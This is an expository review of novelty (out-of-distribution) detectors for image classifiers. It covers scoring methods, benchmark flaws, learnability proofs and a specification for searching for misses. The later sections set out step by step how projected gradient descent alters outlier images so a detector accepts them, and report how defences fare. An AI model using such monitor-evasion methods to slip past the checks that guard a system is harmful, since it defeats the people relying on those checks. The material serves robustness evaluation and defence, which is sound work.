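# Adversarial and human-guided search for inputs that novelty detectors miss

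## What a novelty detector does and what it means for it to miss

A novelty detector is a rule that flags inputs unlike the data a machine-learning model was trained on. Such models tend to do well on inputs that resemble their training data and can fail badly on others. A traffic-sign classifier given a photograph of a cat will label it as some traffic sign, because those are the only labels it can output. The detector should stop the photograph first, so that a person or a safer procedure can take over. Research papers call this task out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. They call data "in-distribution" if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and an outlier is an input that comes from a different one.

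A detector can err by flagging a familiar input, which is a false alarm, or by accepting an outlier as familiar, which is a miss. A false alarm leads someone to do a needless check, which reveals the mistake. After a miss, the model acts on the input and the detector logs it as an ordinary case, so the people who run the system cannot count misses by reading the log.

### Two simple scores

Most detectors compute a novelty score for each input and flag the input when the score exceeds a threshold. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) defines the score so that higher means more unfamiliar. Many other papers reverse the sign, so that lower means more unfamiliar.

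One of the simplest novelty scores is one minus the classifier's confidence. The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum of the results. The confidence is the highest of these probabilities, so an input that gets 98% for its top class scores 0.02, and one that gets 40% scores 0.60. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this score as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and it remains competitive. They also showed that a confidence value means little by itself. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. Real digits mostly got even higher confidence (a random digit beat a random noise image in about 90% of pairs), so confidence was still useful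 for ranking inputs even though it was misleading as a literal probability.

A second kind of score measures distance from the training data. Distances between raw pixels work poorly for this, so *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) uses the network's features, the list of numbers that the layer before the output computes for each image. The method runs every training image through the network, scales each feature list to length one and stores it. It computes and scales a new image's features in the same way, then uses the distance to the k-th nearest stored point as the score, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The detector treats the image as unfamiliar if this distance is large.

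### Why the threshold fixes only one of the two error rates

Write s(x) for the novelty score and t for the threshold. The two error rates are then

- false alarm rate = probability that s(x) > t when x is familiar,
- miss rate = probability that s(x) ≤ t when x is an outlier.

Anyone with familiar data can estimate the false alarm rate. They can sort 1,000 familiar inputs held out of training from lowest to highest novelty score and set the threshold between the 950th and the 951st. The detector will then flag about 5% of future familiar inputs. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of calibration to guarantee a bound on the false alarm rate that holds for any detector at every threshold. The miss rate can't be estimated or bounded this way, because it depends on a distribution of outliers that nobody has a sample of. *The Signal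 in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) notes that a designer would ideally use known outliers to trade one error against the other, but with familiar data alone can only choose a tolerable false alarm rate.

A detector keeps its chosen false alarm rate only as long as the familiar data don't change. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) set thresholds on training data for a 10% false alarm rate across 96 settings, but the rate on test data was 19.4%. Calibrating on held-out test data gave 10.0%.

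The same detector can have very different miss rates for different outliers, even though its false alarm rate stays fixed. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation 1, and a detector flags everything above 1.645, which gives a 5% false alarm rate. If the outliers follow the same curve centred on 2, the detector misses about 36% of them. If they are centred on −2 instead, it misses more than 99.9%.

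A more sophisticated score cannot avoid this problem in general either. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) restates the classical result that the best possible score at any false alarm rate is the ratio of the outlier density to the familiar density at x, so the best score changes with the outliers. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that, with no restriction on where outliers may lie, no algorithm can learn to detect them reliably from familiar examples alone, even if outliers and familiar data never overlap. This is because any finite sample fits infinitely many borders between the two. The paper also shows that learning becomes possible under some restrictions, such as a fixed minimum distance between outliers and familiar data. Detectors that do well in practice may rely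 on an assumption of this sort, and whether it holds for the outliers that a system will meet is an empirical question.

### AUROC, FPR95 and what they leave out

Researchers test novelty detectors on a proxy test set, a fixed collection of outliers that stands in for the unfamiliar cases they expect in use. They usually summarise the result with two figures.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random outlier gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar input. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. The 90% for digits against noise was an AUROC. The curve plots the share of outliers flagged against the share of familiar inputs flagged as the threshold changes. Because AUROC covers every threshold, it can be used to compare detectors without choosing one, but it gives little information about performance at any particular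 threshold.

FPR95 is measured at a single threshold, the one at which the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs. It is the share of outliers accepted as familiar at that threshold, which is the miss rate on the test outliers at a 5% false alarm rate. The name is confusing because "FPR" stands for false positive rate, and papers differ on which inputs count as positives. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) spells out the usual convention, in which familiar inputs are the positives and a false positive is therefore a miss. Paplhám and colleagues treat outliers as the positives, so the same term means the share of familiar inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers.

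Suppose a team sets its threshold to flag 5% of familiar inputs. In a test, the detector flags 50 of 1,000 fresh familiar inputs and 990 of 1,000 proxy outliers. The FPR95 is 1%, and the AUROC must lie between 0.9405 and 0.9995. The lower bound is 0.95 × 0.99, the share of pairs in which only the outlier is flagged. These would be excellent results on most benchmarks.

Suppose also that the proxy set lacks one kind of outlier, and that the detector flags only 20% of these inputs, so 80% pass as familiar. If this kind makes up a tenth of the outliers met in use, the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 80% = 8.9%, about nine times the reported figure. If it makes up half, the rate is 40.5%. The calculation of FPR95 and AUROC uses neither the 80% nor this kind's share of outliers, and a larger proxy set of the same composition would only estimate the 1% more precisely.

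Gaps of this size turn up between collections that researchers did test. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Sun and colleagues, an older distance score, the Mahalanobis distance, missed 6% of one set of scene photographs (iSUN) and 83.5% of another (Places365) at the same 5% false alarm rate. Their own nearest-neighbour score was more even, from 18.5% to 47.8% over five collections. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, tried a score that measures how much a detector's output wobbles when noise disturbs the image, and it missed 48% of house-number photographs but 84% of texture images. A team that had tested the Mahalanobis score on iSUN alone would have reported something close to a solved problem. Using several collections helps, and it is common practice, but Yoon and colleagues point out that variation within a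 single kind of outlier also leaves gaps: a few thousand cat photographs do not cover every combination of fur, eye colour and pose. (Some standard collections also contain familiar objects by mistake, which distorts the figures in its own way.)

### Where misses come from

Misses need not be random, as the two simple scores illustrate. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that neither score measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. Confidence measures how strongly the classifier favors one of its labels over the others. Feature distance measures whether an input produces unusual features, and a network learns only features that help distinguish its training classes.

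Their clearest demonstration used a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, with dogs as the outliers. Since nothing in training required the network to separate cats from dogs, the two overlapped in feature space, and the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Confidence can be low for familiar inputs, such as photographs that show several ImageNet objects at once, and it is often high for outliers. Over 14 ImageNet models, the scores built on the classifier's output had an average FPR95 above 60%. Larger models reduce the problem slowly. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on examples of both ImageNet and a difficult set of new classes, but it could not fully separate the two, even with features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data.

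Li and colleagues conclude that the whole approach is misspecified, which is persuasive as an explanation of where misses come from. If representing a difference did not help the network with its training task, every input that differs only in that respect is likely to pass. The result is a blind spot, a region or kind of input where failures concentrate. As a judgment of usefulness, though, the conclusion seems too strong, because these scores often rank outliers above familiar inputs.

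### Misses and unknown unknowns

Related research looks for errors made by the classifier itself. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, call a wrong prediction with low confidence a known unknown and a wrong prediction with high confidence an unknown unknown. They take this distinction from the work on Beat the Machine, a scheme for paying people to find such errors. Their example is a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the classifier can rely on it alone, and it then labels a white dog a cat with high confidence.

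The white dog is an outlier because white dogs were absent from the training data. Whether it is also a miss depends on the detector. If the novelty score is one minus the classifier's confidence, the detector accepts every input whose confidence is at least 1 − t. Let "highly confident" mean that same level. Then every confident error on an outlier is a miss, and every miss that the classifier gets wrong is an unknown unknown. When the classifier has no label for an outlier's class, any answer it gives is wrong, so among these outliers the misses and the unknown unknowns are the same inputs.

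Change either condition and they come apart.

| Case | Miss? | Unknown unknown? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted outlier, classifier confidently wrong | Yes | Yes |
| Accepted outlier, classifier right | Yes | No |
| Accepted outlier, classifier wrong with low confidence (needs a score other than confidence) | Yes | No |
| Flagged outlier, classifier confidently wrong (needs a score other than confidence) | No | Yes |
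| Familiar input, classifier confidently wrong | No | Yes |

Changing the score does not guarantee a check independent of the classifier. A distance score might flag the white dog even though the classifier labels it a cat, but it might also miss the dog if it uses features from the same classifier and those features encode little besides colour.

Classifiers often give the right answer on outliers that a detector accepts. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened CIFAR-10 test images by a factor of two and found that accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. If brightened images count as outliers, a detector that accepts them all has a miss rate of 100%, but about four out of five of those misses do no harm because the classifier still labels the image correctly. Confident errors on familiar inputs are the more worrying mismatch between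 novelty and error. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier misclassified fewer than 2% of ordinary test digits, but its average confidence on those errors was 86%. A perfect novelty detector would accept all of the misclassified digits because they are familiar inputs.

Guérin and colleagues infer that researchers should judge a safety monitor by the classifier errors it stops and drop the question of novelty. Measurements by Paplhám and colleagues support part of this. They ranked fourteen uncertainty methods by how well each detected outliers, then by how well each identified inputs on which the predictor did worse than the best possible predictor would. On CIFAR-10, the two rankings were almost unrelated under their main measure of loss, with correlations of 0.18 for outliers near the familiar data and 0.04 for those far from it. On a set of face photographs with age estimates, the rankings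 agreed moderately, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.47. A good outlier detector is therefore not reliably a good error detector, though how much the rankings differ depends on the data and the loss. Counting errors also requires a true label for each input, which some systems do not have.

An agent that learns from a designed reward is such a system. It picks actions to collect reward, a number that a designer's formula assigns to what happens, and the formula covers only the situations that the designer had in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a designer writes a reward that works well for a robot crossing grass and dirt, but the robot then enters a world that also contains lava, which the reward wasn't designed to handle. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) notes that someone who designs a driving reward in clear weather may forget to specify that the car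 should slow down on a wet road. Both are hazardous shifts, changes in the inputs that make a system's decisions or its reward untrustworthy and could cause harm. A detector that flags the lava or the wet road gives the agent a reason to stop, slow down or ask. If the detector misses it, the agent keeps relying on the reward and may pursue it competently even though it no longer matches what the designer wanted.

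## Deciding what counts as a miss and where to search

Before searching for misses, a team has to decide which inputs are truly outliers and which outliers are hazardous. It also has to decide what the searcher may change about an input and how much of the detector's workings the searcher can see. Without these decisions, two people can look at the same accepted image and disagree about whether the detector failed.

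### What makes an input an outlier

The white dog in Lakkaraju and colleagues' paper was an outlier in the sense used so far. But the classifier had a label for dogs, so one could also say the dog was familiar and the classifier should have recognised it.

OpenOOD, the standard benchmark for image detectors, follows the second view. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) count an image as an outlier only if its true label is not one of the classifier's classes. A blurry photograph of a dog still counts as familiar if the classifier has a dog class. The brightened CIFAR-10 images of Guérin and colleagues are also familiar under this rule, so accepting them is not a miss.

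Photographs that show several things need a further rule. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) studies detectors for ImageNet-1K, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It counts an image as an outlier only if no object from any of those classes appears in the image, even in the background. Most test sets are built on the assumption that their images meet this rule, but few of the sets checked in the paper satisfied it.

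### Familiar objects in ImageNet outlier sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues looked at 400 random images from each of the common outlier sets and counted those that showed an ImageNet object, leaving out unclear cases. The share was 59.5% for Places (scenes), 57.0% for Species (animals, plants and fungi) and 53.4% for SSB-easy, which draws its classes from a larger version of ImageNet. It was 41.6% for the companion set SSB-hard and 25.6% for Textures. Only OpenImage-O (4.9%) and a set of iNaturalist plants (2.5%) were below 5%.

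Some outlier categories duplicate a familiar class. The hayfields in Places match ImageNet's hay class, and the fungi in Species largely coincide with ImageNet's mushrooms. In other images the label is correct but the photograph also shows something familiar, such as a plate beside a table knife or a zebra in the "striped" texture category.

These images penalise good detectors. One photograph of an empty desert road includes a roadside pole, which is an ImageNet object. A strong network, a Vision Transformer (ViT), confidently recognised the pole, and the benchmark recorded a miss. A weaker network overlooked the pole, had low confidence and got credit for flagging the image. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed such images from their Species sample, the ViT's recorded miss rate fell by 25.6 points with the confidence score and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance, so the contamination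 had also hidden part of the difference between the two scores.

A detector that flags every true outlier would still record a high miss rate on a set like this. If 57% of the supposed outliers are familiar and the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, its recorded miss rate is 0.57 × 95%, or about 54%.

The problem is worse for a search than for an average score, because a search collects only the images that the detector accepts. In Species, 57% of the sampled images showed a familiar object, but the share was over 85% among those that one strong detector accepted. Most "misses" gathered from this set would therefore be correct decisions.

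A team can also make the opposite mistake and leave its outliers in the training data. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, tested a detector on scanned documents, with memos as the outliers, and got an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than chance. Memos were one of the classes in the training data, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. Removing them and retraining the network raised the AUROC to 0.911. Balachandran then devised a warning sign for this mistake and checked 24 standard benchmark pairs for it. The sign appeared in only one pair, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the outliers, which is hard for other reasons. The standard benchmarks therefore seem free of this mistake, but a team that creates its own outliers by setting aside a class could easily make it.

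### How NINCO was built and what it revealed

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a cleaner test set called NINCO, for "No ImageNet Class Objects". It has 5,879 images in 64 outlier classes. Species supplied 35 of the classes, and the rest came from collections of food, scenes and household objects or from websites.

They first checked each candidate class against dictionary definitions, Wikipedia and biological taxonomies. An image had to match no keyword of any ImageNet class. Sumatran orangutans failed this test because the ImageNet class lists the plain word "orangutan", even though the scientific name it gives covers only the Bornean species. Northern elephant seals would pass, since they are not sea lions.

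The three researchers then inspected every image themselves instead of hiring annotators. Because nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, they displayed a ViT's five most likely ImageNet classes beside each photograph. They removed an image if an object from any of the 1,000 classes was even partly visible, if they could not decide whether one was, or if the outlier was missing, as in photographs of animal tracks. They argue that software cannot do this filtering, because a good enough filter would already solve the problem that the test set poses.

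NINCO still can't measure how often a deployed detector misses novel inputs. Its classes were chosen for variety and difficulty, and the NINCO paper notes that nobody can sample at random from all the concepts a system might encounter. The dataset also excludes ambiguous images, which makes its labels cleaner but leaves out inputs that a deployed detector will face.

The best detector Bitterwolf and colleagues tested, a ViT with the Mahalanobis distance, missed 27.5% of outliers on average over the 64 classes at a 5% false alarm rate. The same network's confidence score missed 51.9%. Despite the better average, the Mahalanobis detector missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often labelled as sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which it labelled as bagels. They therefore recommend reporting the result for every class as well as the mean.

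They also made 17 "unit tests", each with 400 synthetic images that any good detector should flag, such as plain black or white ones. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. Three feature-based scores, including the Mahalanobis distance, failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. With one network, ConvNeXt, the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image, while the simple confidence score accepted none. A covered lens or a broken camera could produce such images, but a search limited to natural photographs would not include them.

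### OpenOOD and its near and far outliers

*OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, divided outlier sets into near and far. Near outliers show new kinds of object in a similar style to the training images, while far outliers also differ obviously in style. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are other small photographs of objects, and the far sets include handwritten digits, textures and scenes.

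That division was hard to apply to the 1,000 varied classes of ImageNet, so OpenOOD v1.5 sorts the ImageNet outlier sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. It labels SSB-hard and NINCO as near, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as far. On ImageNet, "far" therefore means that existing detectors performed well on a set. They may still miss other inputs that look very different from photographs, such as the black images on which the Mahalanobis distance failed.

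Version 1.5 also supplies separate outliers for tuning, because many researchers had tuned their detectors on the test outliers. It fixed a flaw in the first version, where some training outliers came from the same categories as the test outliers, which turned the task into ordinary classification. For the CIFAR benchmarks, the maintainers use versions of two outlier sets with about 2,500 overlapping images removed. On ImageNet, SSB-hard supplies 49,000 of the near outliers and NINCO supplies 5,879. Given what Bitterwolf and colleagues found in SSB-hard and Textures, a person should look at any apparent miss from either set before counting it.

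OpenOOD remains the common reference in 2026. *RankOOD* (2026) compares its new method with 35 earlier ones in separate tables for near and far OOD inputs. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) keeps OpenOOD's official groups and adds an "extreme" group. Medical imaging has its own version, *OpenMIBOOD* (2025).

No detector performs best on all of OpenOOD's datasets. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the ResNet-50 network and found that performance depended strongly on how the detector and the training method interacted. A search should therefore target the exact model and detector a team will use, since results for the same detector on another network may not carry over.

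### Why no detector can be good against every outlier

The search space is the set of inputs that a search may propose. A team has to state it because a detector can only be good relative to some set of outliers. Two groups of researchers have proved versions of this claim.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, consider a detector that judges each input separately by a single score. If different inputs can share a score, which is true of practically any score on images, there is always a different distribution whose scores are distributed exactly like those of familiar data. This holds even if the score uses exact knowledge of the familiar distribution. The detector does no better than guessing on these outliers, so at a 5% false alarm rate it misses 95% of them.

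To illustrate the proof, suppose the familiar data are rolls of a fair die and the score depends on the probability of each roll. Every roll has probability 1/6 and gets the same score, so the detector cannot distinguish the fair die from one that always lands on six. Many rolls together would reveal the difference, but the detector scores each roll separately.

The die example also shows a limit of the result, because a six is a possible familiar roll. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath think real outliers usually don't overlap with familiar data. For example, sampling from a distribution of animals and vehicles should never produce a house number. If there is no overlap, a perfect model of the familiar density gives every outlier a density of zero and detects them all. They therefore blame model inaccuracy when models trained on CIFAR-10 give house numbers a higher density than their own training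 images.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask whether an algorithm can learn a good detector from familiar examples alone. They consider a family of situations, each with its own familiar and outlier distributions. Detection is learnable if some algorithm approaches the best rule available to it as the training data grow, with one guaranteed rate for the whole family. They prove that:

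- If the family contains every possible situation, detection is not learnable, whatever set of rules the algorithm chooses from. The only exception is the trivial case in which all the rules accept and flag the same inputs.
- If outliers and familiar data never overlap, detection is still not learnable under three conditions. For every input, at least one rule flags it; the set of rules has limited complexity (a finite VC dimension); and there is no finite limit on how many inputs a rule may accept.
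- If there are only finitely many familiar distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, one rule can come arbitrarily close to the best possible result on the familiar data and on every allowed kind of outlier at once.

The last result shows most directly why the search space matters, because the same rule must handle each kind of outlier added to the family. *On the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a 2024 extension, proves similar impossibility results when AUROC is the measure of success.

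Fang and colleagues also show that, with enough data, the nearest-neighbour method succeeds on far outliers if a fixed gap separates them from the familiar data, the inputs are bounded and the familiar classes are themselves learnable. They leave the question open for near outliers, which may overlap with the familiar data.

These theorems show that a searcher with no restrictions can expect to find misses in any detector, but not that a particular detector will fail on the outliers a particular system meets. Finding a miss therefore means little unless we know where the input came from. A search that finds nothing is evidence only about the inputs it could have proposed.

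### The case against classifier-based detectors

In a 2025 position paper, Li and colleagues argue that classifier-based detection is misspecified and that the usual repairs do not help enough. One such repair is to use only the features that best separate outliers from familiar data. When they chose the best features for one ImageNet outlier set, detection with the Mahalanobis distance improved on that set but got worse on Textures and iNaturalist. The right choice of features depended on outliers that a designer would not normally have.

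Another repair is to give the classifier an extra class for "anything else" and train it on sample outliers. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the sample outliers. It then detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. If a team retrains its detector on the misses from a search, the repair may likewise cover only similar cases.

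Li and colleagues also reject models of the familiar data's density, because a low density is not the same as a high probability of being an outlier. Their apparent disagreement with Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath is largely about whether familiar data and outliers overlap. Li and colleagues illustrate their point with two overlapping bell curves, where a wrong model of the familiar data can detect outliers better than the true one. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove the same thing for overlapping distributions but doubt that real image sets overlap.

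Balachandran partly answers the position paper. The memo failure, which had looked like a basic limit of the method, disappeared once the test was built correctly, so some bad scores reflect faulty tests. On clean tests, however, Balachandran found much the same gap as Li and colleagues. Across 19 settings, a simple classifier trained with labelled outliers separated them from familiar data with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted to familiar data alone closed the gap.

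This suggests that the network often contains the needed information, but that familiar data do not show which part of it to use. If so, the case for searching is stronger than the position paper implies, because a search supplies the missing examples. Those examples help only to the extent that future outliers resemble them.

### Harm, allowed changes and access

Guérin and colleagues point out that whether an input is an outlier depends on the task and the training data, not on the classifier. Whether missing it does harm depends on what the classifier outputs and what the system does next. Mistaking a donut for a bagel is harmless in a photo album but could matter in an app that counts calories. A harm criterion should therefore be based on a consequence that someone can check. Averages are a poor substitute. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that a 20% miss rate on single-colour images might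 be very bad in practice but barely affect a mean over many classes.

The team must also specify which inputs a searcher may start from and how the searcher may change them. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, point out that research on attacks mixes two goals, fooling the classifier and fooling the detector. Suppose a searcher adds faint noise to a photograph of a dog and the classifier calls it a truck. Lorenz and colleagues want detectors to flag such images. Under OpenOOD's rule, the detector should accept the image because it still shows a dog and is therefore familiar. If the searcher instead alters a true outlier and the detector accepts it, that is a miss under both rules, as long as the change is small enough to leave the content alone.

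Access determines how efficiently the searcher can work:

- With gradients, the searcher can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the novelty score, and so move directly towards acceptance.
- With scores only, the searcher can compare candidates and keep the ones that look more familiar to the detector, but needs many more queries.
- With alarms only, the searcher learns whether a candidate passed but not how close a flagged one came.

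A searcher with gradients can do everything the other two can. Finding no misses with gradients is therefore stronger evidence than finding none with only alarms, provided the search space and effort are similar. To keep the effort similar, the specification should also limit the number of queries.

### A specification for one detector

A hypothetical car has a classifier that reads traffic signs from its camera. A nearest-neighbour novelty score, with its threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, determines whether each reading goes to the speed control. The team could write down the following before its search.

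| Decision | Specification |
|---|---|
| Outlier definition | A camera image that contains no real traffic sign from the classifier's list, even in the background. A dirty, snowy or blurred sign from the list is familiar. A picture of a sign on an advertisement is not a real sign. |
| Harm criterion | The detector accepts the outlier, and the classifier's reading would change the car's speed by more than 10 km/h or make it stop. |
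| Allowed changes | Any object, weather, lighting or camera fault that could occur on a public road, including a black image. No editing of pixels after the camera has taken the image. |
| Access | Novelty scores and classifier readings for up to 10,000 images. No gradients. |
| Disputed labels | Two traffic engineers judge each image without seeing the score or the reading. A third decides if they disagree. If the third is also unsure, the team leaves the image out of the count of misses and reports it separately. |

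If the detector accepts a snow-covered stop sign and the classifier misreads it, that is a classifier error, not a miss. Accepting a bakery's shop sign is a miss. It is harmless if the classifier reads the sign as a parking sign, because the car does not change its speed, but hazardous if the classifier reads it as a 100 km/h limit and the car would speed up from 50 km/h.

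## Altering inputs with gradients to hide their novelty

A searcher who can compute gradients can use them to disguise an outlier that the detector flags, such as a house number shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier. They change each pixel slightly until the detector accepts the image. The image still shows a house number, so the detector has missed an outlier. This is called an adversarial attack. Researchers developed such attacks to make classifiers give wrong labels, and most published attacks on novelty detectors reuse the same algorithm, projected gradient descent (PGD).

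### Projected gradient descent on the novelty score

Let x be the outlier, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, and let s be the novelty score. The searcher looks for an altered image x′ that solves this problem:

minimise s(x′), subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The limit ε is meant to keep the image's content the same. For CIFAR-10, researchers usually set it to 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this limit lets every value change by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) shows images before and after such a change, and the pairs look alike.

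PGD finds an approximate solution by repeating three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of s at the current image. For each pixel value, it gives the rate at which the score would rise if that value rose.
2. Move every pixel value by a fixed amount α in the direction that lowers the score. In symbols, x′ becomes x′ − α · sign(∇s(x′)).
3. Project the result back into the allowed set. Any value that has moved more than ε from the original goes back to the nearest allowed value, and all values stay between 0 and 1.

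Azizmalayeri and colleagues use a step size of α = 2.5ε/N for an attack of N steps. With ten steps and a limit ε of 8 levels, each step is 2 levels. Suppose a pixel value starts at 100 and lowering it always lowers the score. The first four steps take it to 98, 96, 94 and 92. The fifth takes it to 90, and the projection returns it to 92. In practice the attack starts from a random point inside the allowed set, because a search that only follows the local slope can get stuck.

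The step uses only the sign of the gradient because the limit applies to each pixel value separately. Under a linear approximation, the score falls most when every value moves by the full ε. The predicted fall is then ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If ε is 8/255 and the absolute gradient averages 0.005, the predicted fall is (8/255) × 3,072 × 0.005, or about 0.48. This would lower a novelty score of 0.60 to about 0.12, although a typical pixel value contributes less than 0.0002 to the change. The attack recomputes the gradient after every step because real scores are not linear.

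Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the detector on the altered image, but if an attack fails, a longer or better-designed one might still succeed. An AUROC measured under attack is therefore an upper bound on the detector's AUROC against the best possible attack within the same limit.

### Three attacks that papers confuse

The same algorithm can serve three different purposes:

- **Hiding an outlier** lowers the novelty score of an outlier until the detector accepts it. This produces a miss.
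- **Raising an alarm** increases the novelty score of a familiar input until the detector flags it. This produces a false alarm.
- **Fooling the classifier** changes the label that the classifier gives to a familiar input. The attack ignores the novelty score.

The gradient step that hides an outlier differs only in sign from the one that makes a familiar input raise a false alarm. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, write both as one formula with a factor of +1 for familiar inputs and −1 for outliers. The names of these attacks are less clear because they depend on how a paper defines its score. Stoica and colleagues use a score that rises with familiarity, so their "PGD-max" hides outliers and their "PGD-min" raises false alarms. With a score that rises with novelty, the names would mean the opposite.

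Attacking the classifier is a weak test of how well a novelty detector withstands attack. Open-Set Adversarial Defense (OSAD), a method that trains a network to remove adversarial noise, was originally tested for outlier detection in this way. Azizmalayeri and colleagues altered familiar images to attack either the classifier or the novelty score, then compared the effects. OSAD's AUROC was 0.827 without an attack, 0.813 under the attack on the classifier, and 0.544 under the attack on the novelty score. Classification accuracy showed the reverse pattern, at 41.9% under the attack on the classifier and 77.7% under the attack on the score.

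Lorenz and colleagues also attacked only the classifier, but deliberately. They tested whether 16 detectors from OpenOOD that work with an already trained network would flag familiar images altered to make the classifier mislabel them. On CIFAR-10, PGD at 8/255 fooled the classifier 99.9% of the time. At a 5% false alarm rate, the confidence score missed 99.3% of the altered images, the nearest-neighbour score 64.9% and the Mahalanobis distance 47.8%. Lorenz and colleagues judged all 16 detectors inadequate and credited only the two based on the Mahalanobis distance with partial success.

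How well the altered images evaded detection depended on the attack. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, fooled the classifier every time, but the confidence score accepted only 39.8% of its images. A likely reason is that DeepFool stops just past the point where two classes are equally probable, so confidence is low, while PGD keeps going until the classifier is confidently wrong.

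The altered photographs are still familiar under OpenOOD's rule, so these percentages are not miss rates. The attack was not aimed at the Mahalanobis distance, so the results do not show that it resists attack. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues aimed PGD at the Mahalanobis score of a Vision Transformer, its AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.495 when they hid outliers and to 0.136 when they raised false alarms. The two papers used different networks, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but a detector that appears robust under an attack on the classifier can fail under an attack on its own score.

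### Adversarial training and the 2022 re-tests

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks each training image with PGD and then adjusts the network to give the right output on the altered version. This protects a classifier only on familiar images, because the training data contains no outliers.

Jiefeng Chen and colleagues extended the idea to outliers in 2020 with a method called ALOE, which trains on two kinds of altered image. For a familiar image, the correct output is its class. For a sample outlier, the correct output is an equal probability for every class, which gives low confidence and therefore a high novelty score. With J for the training loss and λ for the weight on outliers, the network minimises

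average over familiar images of max J(x′, true class) + λ · average over sample outliers of max J(x′, equal probabilities),

where each maximum covers all x′ within ε of the original image, and PGD approximates it. The ALOE paper reported good robustness on CIFAR-10, but it tested changes of at most 1/255, a single colour level. A related method, ATOM, picks the most informative outliers from a large pool and alters only the outliers during training.

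Azizmalayeri and colleagues re-tested these and other defences at 8/255 with attacks aimed directly at the novelty score. They also proposed a defence, the Adversarially Trained Discriminator (ATD). The table gives the AUROC averaged over eight outlier sets, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data.

| Detector | No attack | Outliers hidden | Alarms raised | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, confidence | 0.975 | 0.172 | 0.448 | 0.002 |
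| Vision Transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.495 | 0.136 | 0.000 |
| ALOE, confidence | 0.843 | 0.538 | 0.664 | 0.287 |
| ATOM | 0.983 | 0.447 | 0.156 | 0.067 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.862 | 0.837 | 0.693 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector's ranking has reversed, so altered outliers look more familiar to it than real familiar images. The paper's abstract reports that almost all the earlier defences did worse than random guessing. This is true when the attacker alters both the outliers and the familiar images, which the paper's appendix calls less reasonable in practice than altering only one of them. When only the outliers were altered, ALOE and several other adversarially trained detectors stayed slightly above 0.5, which is still close to useless.

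ATOM's result is the more telling one, since its training had prepared it for hidden outliers. It had the second-highest AUROC in the table without an attack and fell below chance when the attack hid outliers. (How ATOM handles outliers created by a generative model is a separate question.)

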